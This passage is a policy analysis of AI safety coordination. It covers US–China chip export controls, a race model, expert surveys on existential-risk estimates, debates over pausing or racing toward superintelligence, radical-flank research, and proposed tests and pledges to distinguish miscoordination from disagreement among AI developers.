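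Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has changed the limits several times. Many safety advocates support these export controls, but others think the controls endanger the agreement with China that safety will eventually require.

Anthropic argues for controls in *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (Anthropic, 2026). It says that America and its democratic allies have a tenuous lead. It wants tighter limits on chips and chip-making equipment, and action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. The aim is to stop authoritarian governments from using the democracies' best technology.

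People worried about AI safety also value a lead because a developer with a rival close behind cannot easily stop to fix a dangerous model. Chip controls do not depend on China's goodwill, and they are practical because governments can put pressure on the few companies able to make the most advanced chips. Supporters add that China might bargain more seriously if it stood to gain from having the controls relaxed.

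Advocates of cooperation point out that an uncontrolled AI built in China could harm Americans as much as one built in the United States. Export controls may delay such a system, but they do not make Chinese developers more careful. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign governments would find harder to monitor. Chinese officials who see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back may see a proposed safety agreement the same way.

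Some evidence suggests that talks are possible. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed limits that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval. In November 2024, while the controls were in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This weakens the claim that controls rule out cooperation, though neither side had to give up anything it was known to want. But China had suspended nuclear arms talks that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it does sometimes link safety to other disputes.

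During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. Amodei wants a similar approach to AI, using export controls to protect the lead over China while seeking narrow agreements with it. The two policies conflict only to the extent that controls make China less willing to agree, or that the United States would have to relax them to get an agreement.

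The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why people with the same aim can disagree about that combination. In the version where all information is public, safety equals lead divided by enmity, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chooses 40% safety. If controls widen the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, safety rises to 60%. If they also double the enmity, safety is 30%, lower than it was without controls. Controls increase safety in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

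Nobody has measured either effect for the United States and China, so most of this dispute is about facts. Supporters of both policies could learn more from how China responds to a specific offer, such as joint testing for biological dangers without any change to the controls. If China accepted, advocates of cooperation would have less reason to oppose the controls. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might object to the controls or might not want the tests.

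## Surveys and interviews: do safety actors share an aim?

Better communication can solve a coordination problem only if the players already want roughly the same result. Safety actors all want to avoid a catastrophe, but surveys and interviews show that they disagree widely about how likely one is and how to prevent it.

### What safety researchers think went wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

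| Mistake | People who raised it |
| --- | --- |
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and governments | 3 |

Each count is a minimum, because not every subject came up in every interview.

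Some of the criticisms contradict one another. Four people thought some safety advocates sounded too extreme or weird, but the researcher David Krueger thought advocates were too scared to say plainly that AI might take over. Three people opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. Daniel Filan compared AI companies to oil companies, and thought that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Jamie Bernardi, however, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention to AI.

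Everyone McLean interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample leaves out the widest disagreements. But McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would make the field look more divided than it is. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential group that several interviewees criticised. The most recent interviews are also nearly three years old, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

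### How far estimates of the risk vary

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about the danger gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand. These people had chosen to attend, so they don't represent the public or AI researchers.

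Leaders of safety work disagree about the size of the risk too. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, but the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to race, the game changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of disaster rose above about 34%. At least half of the summit's respondents gave a figure below that, and at least a quarter gave one above it. The comparison is loose, because the respondents estimated the overall risk this century, not the risk from a particular race. Still, with estimates this far apart, two people who equally want to avoid disaster could disagree about whether better assurances between developers would help.

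Different forecasts also led to different priorities. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI systems from seizing power, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Respondents agreed more about the risk of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted the field to do more work on it. One critic objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and circulated memos in favour of that priority.

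AI experts outside the safety field are more sceptical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows their average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
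| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but they disagreed about whether people exaggerate those risks. Respondents' beliefs about the technology also correlated with their policy preferences. Those who wanted to build AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. This suggests that the policy dispute is partly about facts.

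Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety research, and concluded that safety advocates should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but the concern may have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the research. The sample was also weak, because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied and at most about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

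People who work on foreign policy and national security disagree about what kind of agreement could work. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. A pact between a few companies would make much more sense to the first group. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and that pessimism could discourage cooperation, as in a stag hunt.

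National security professionals may be more worried than the policy of racing to stay ahead of China implies. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an announcement by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% of respondents in a 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), supported the survey. But the survey closed before the summer's security incidents, which may have raised estimates further.

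### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, says the safety community has split over whether to race to build superintelligence. The group he calls Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

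Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did.

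People had several reasons for not signing besides wanting to race. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the statement was too vague to turn into law and that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy. Another commenter supported the demand for scientific consensus but not the one for public support, because the public had also opposed smallpox vaccination and seatbelt laws. A third wanted to pursue global coordination while preparing for a race, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone.

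Others objected to the question in Tegmark's title because they feared that asking people to pick a side would turn a range of opinions into two hostile groups whose members would find it harder to change their minds. Tegmark's defenders replied that the two strategies lead to very different results and that treating them as one cause hides this from politicians.

In an informal poll of 39 people on an effective altruism forum, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted a pause now, and 21% wanted a pause after a particular event or threshold. Another 31% wanted some other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. It is unclear which camp the people who wanted a later pause belong to, and the poll was too small to show how common any of these views is.

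The division between the camps also shifted within a year. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and Barak, neither of whom had signed the 2025 statement. Mowshowitz, a critic of the companies' standards, endorsed the statement's full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

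That agreement was possible partly because the statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of one. People who expect to need that option next month can sign the same statement as people who expect never to need it, but they will disagree when the time comes to use it.

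### Working for a halt while preparing for a race

Safety actors can disagree about the best plan and still help one another by pursuing different ones. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply to Tegmark, defines Plan 1 as international coordination to stop the race and Plan 2 as making superintelligence go well despite a race. It argues that the two plans are not opposed. Someone who thinks a halt is unlikely can still agree that it would be good. The essay also argues that Plan 2 has far more funding, so even people who find Plan 2 more promising may think an extra dollar would do more for Plan 1. It gives no figures for either plan.

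The balance of effort matters even when everyone agrees on which plan is better. Suppose 100 people all think preparing for a race is the better plan. If all of them work on it, it has a 40% chance of preventing a disaster. If 20 of them work for a halt instead, preparation still has a 38% chance, because the last 20 people were adding little, and the halt has a 10% chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one plan succeeds is 44%.

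The example assumes that the people working for a halt do not harm preparation. If their campaign lowered the chance that preparation succeeds from 38% to 33%, the group would do slightly worse than if everyone had worked on preparation. The campaign could lower that chance if AI companies stopped sharing information with safety researchers they associated with it. Safety work inside the companies can also make a halt harder to achieve, by making racing look responsible.

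Some evidence suggests that the plans compete. In McLean's interviews, Evan Hubinger criticised Conjecture, a safety-focused company, for opposing responsible scaling policies as too weak. Under these policies, companies adopt stronger safeguards as their models gain more dangerous abilities. People who prefer a halt may fear that lawmakers will be satisfied with these policies. The plans also compete for staff. The essay's author was moving to Plan 1 after three and a half years of alignment research. One commenter on the essay saw a more direct conflict, because people who have given up on stopping the race have a reason to want their side to go faster.

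It is also unclear how many people really support both plans. When one commenter on Tegmark's essay proposed a third group, people who wanted enough resources for both, another called that group "fake" and doubted that anyone with money or influence behaved that way. A defender pointed to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded both technical safety research and work that might lead to international agreements. How much a funder gives to each plan would matter more than whether it supports both in principle, since it could spend a little on a halt and almost everything on preparation.

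### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Campaigners for a halt could help more moderate groups by making those groups' demands look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole cause look extreme. Psychologists have tested both possibilities in other movements.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, described the same way each time, and a second group in the same movement whose demands and tactics varied. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect.

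Radical tactics can still hurt the cause as a whole. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma* (2020), in which people read about protests such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, more extreme protests reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its central cause. A radical group might therefore make a moderate one look better while reducing support for their shared aim.

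Evidence from a real campaign is more encouraging for moderates, but the effect was small. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A United Nations climate summit began the same week and may also have contributed to the rise.

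None of these studies tested an AI campaign, so applying their findings to one is risky. Most campaigners for a halt to AI have radical demands but use ordinary tactics such as petitions and legal protests, and the 2022 experiments give little reason to expect that radical demands alone will help the moderates. The experiments also measured the opinions of the general public, while a moderate AI safety group may depend more on a few officials and company executives, who could respond differently.

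### Telling miscoordination from disagreement

The rough test proposed earlier was to tell each actor what the others intend to do and see who changes course. A researcher could turn it into three questions for an AI developer that opposes a slowdown:

1. What will you do if nothing changes?
2. What would you do if you were certain that your rivals would slow down?
3. What would you do if you also accepted your critics' estimate of the risk?

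If a developer answers the second question by saying it would slow down, it has a coordination problem. If it would change course only in answer to the third, it disagrees about the facts. If it would still refuse, it has different interests or values.

Developers can also face a coordination problem and disagree about the facts at the same time. In the earlier example with two developers, evidence that raised one developer's estimate of the risk from 10% to 40% would make it willing to slow down, but only if it was fairly confident that its rival would slow down too.

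By this test, Amodei disagreed about the facts in 2023. He saw no good use for the extra time a pause would bring, an objection that would have applied even if every rival had agreed to pause. By September 2026 he thought the extra time could be put to good use, but he had a coordination problem because most of his plan depended on other companies or governments.

The employees who signed the July statement also described a coordination problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Altman said in the same week that slowing down as models grew more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*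 (2026).

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Legislators behind three state AI safety laws had recently asked them for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). By early December the companies had not agreed on a slowdown, although Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training. This suggests that missing information was not the only obstacle. The companies still had no way to verify one another's restraint and no clear legal permission to coordinate it, and they may never have agreed on how much slowing the risk justified.

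Other objections would remain even if everyone knew everyone else's plans. Karpf asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, which is a dispute about legitimate authority. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei by accusing American companies of "fearmongering", although the head of China's Ministry of State Security warned of dangers from AI around the same time. A promise by American companies to slow down would not by itself convince an official who thought the warnings were a tactic.

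Conditional promises can reveal more than ordinary surveys. Tegmark invited company employees who were afraid to sign the 2025 statement to say "I'll sign this if N others from my company do" and choose the number. One employee had told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing. Such a promise could address that employee's fear, but not Barak's objection that the statement was wrong.

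*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) makes a similar proposal with higher stakes. It suggests surveying researchers at the leading AI companies, possibly including Chinese ones, and then inviting them to pledge to walk out if enough others also pledge.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Ten would walk out whatever the others did, 20 would join if at least 15 others went, 30 would join if at least 25 others went, and 40 would refuse in any case. Without a pledge, only the first ten leave, but 60 would leave under a pledge that takes effect at 60 signatures. Miscoordination therefore explains why 50 of the 90 who stay without a pledge do so. A poll that asked only whether people supported a walkout would miss this.

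Researchers might overstate their willingness to leave in an anonymous survey, since their answers don't commit them to anything. A binding pledge would be a better test, and so would asking the 40 who refuse what would change their minds. If most of them named evidence about the risk, safety advocates could try to provide it, but if most named their salary or shares, more evidence probably wouldn't persuade them to leave.
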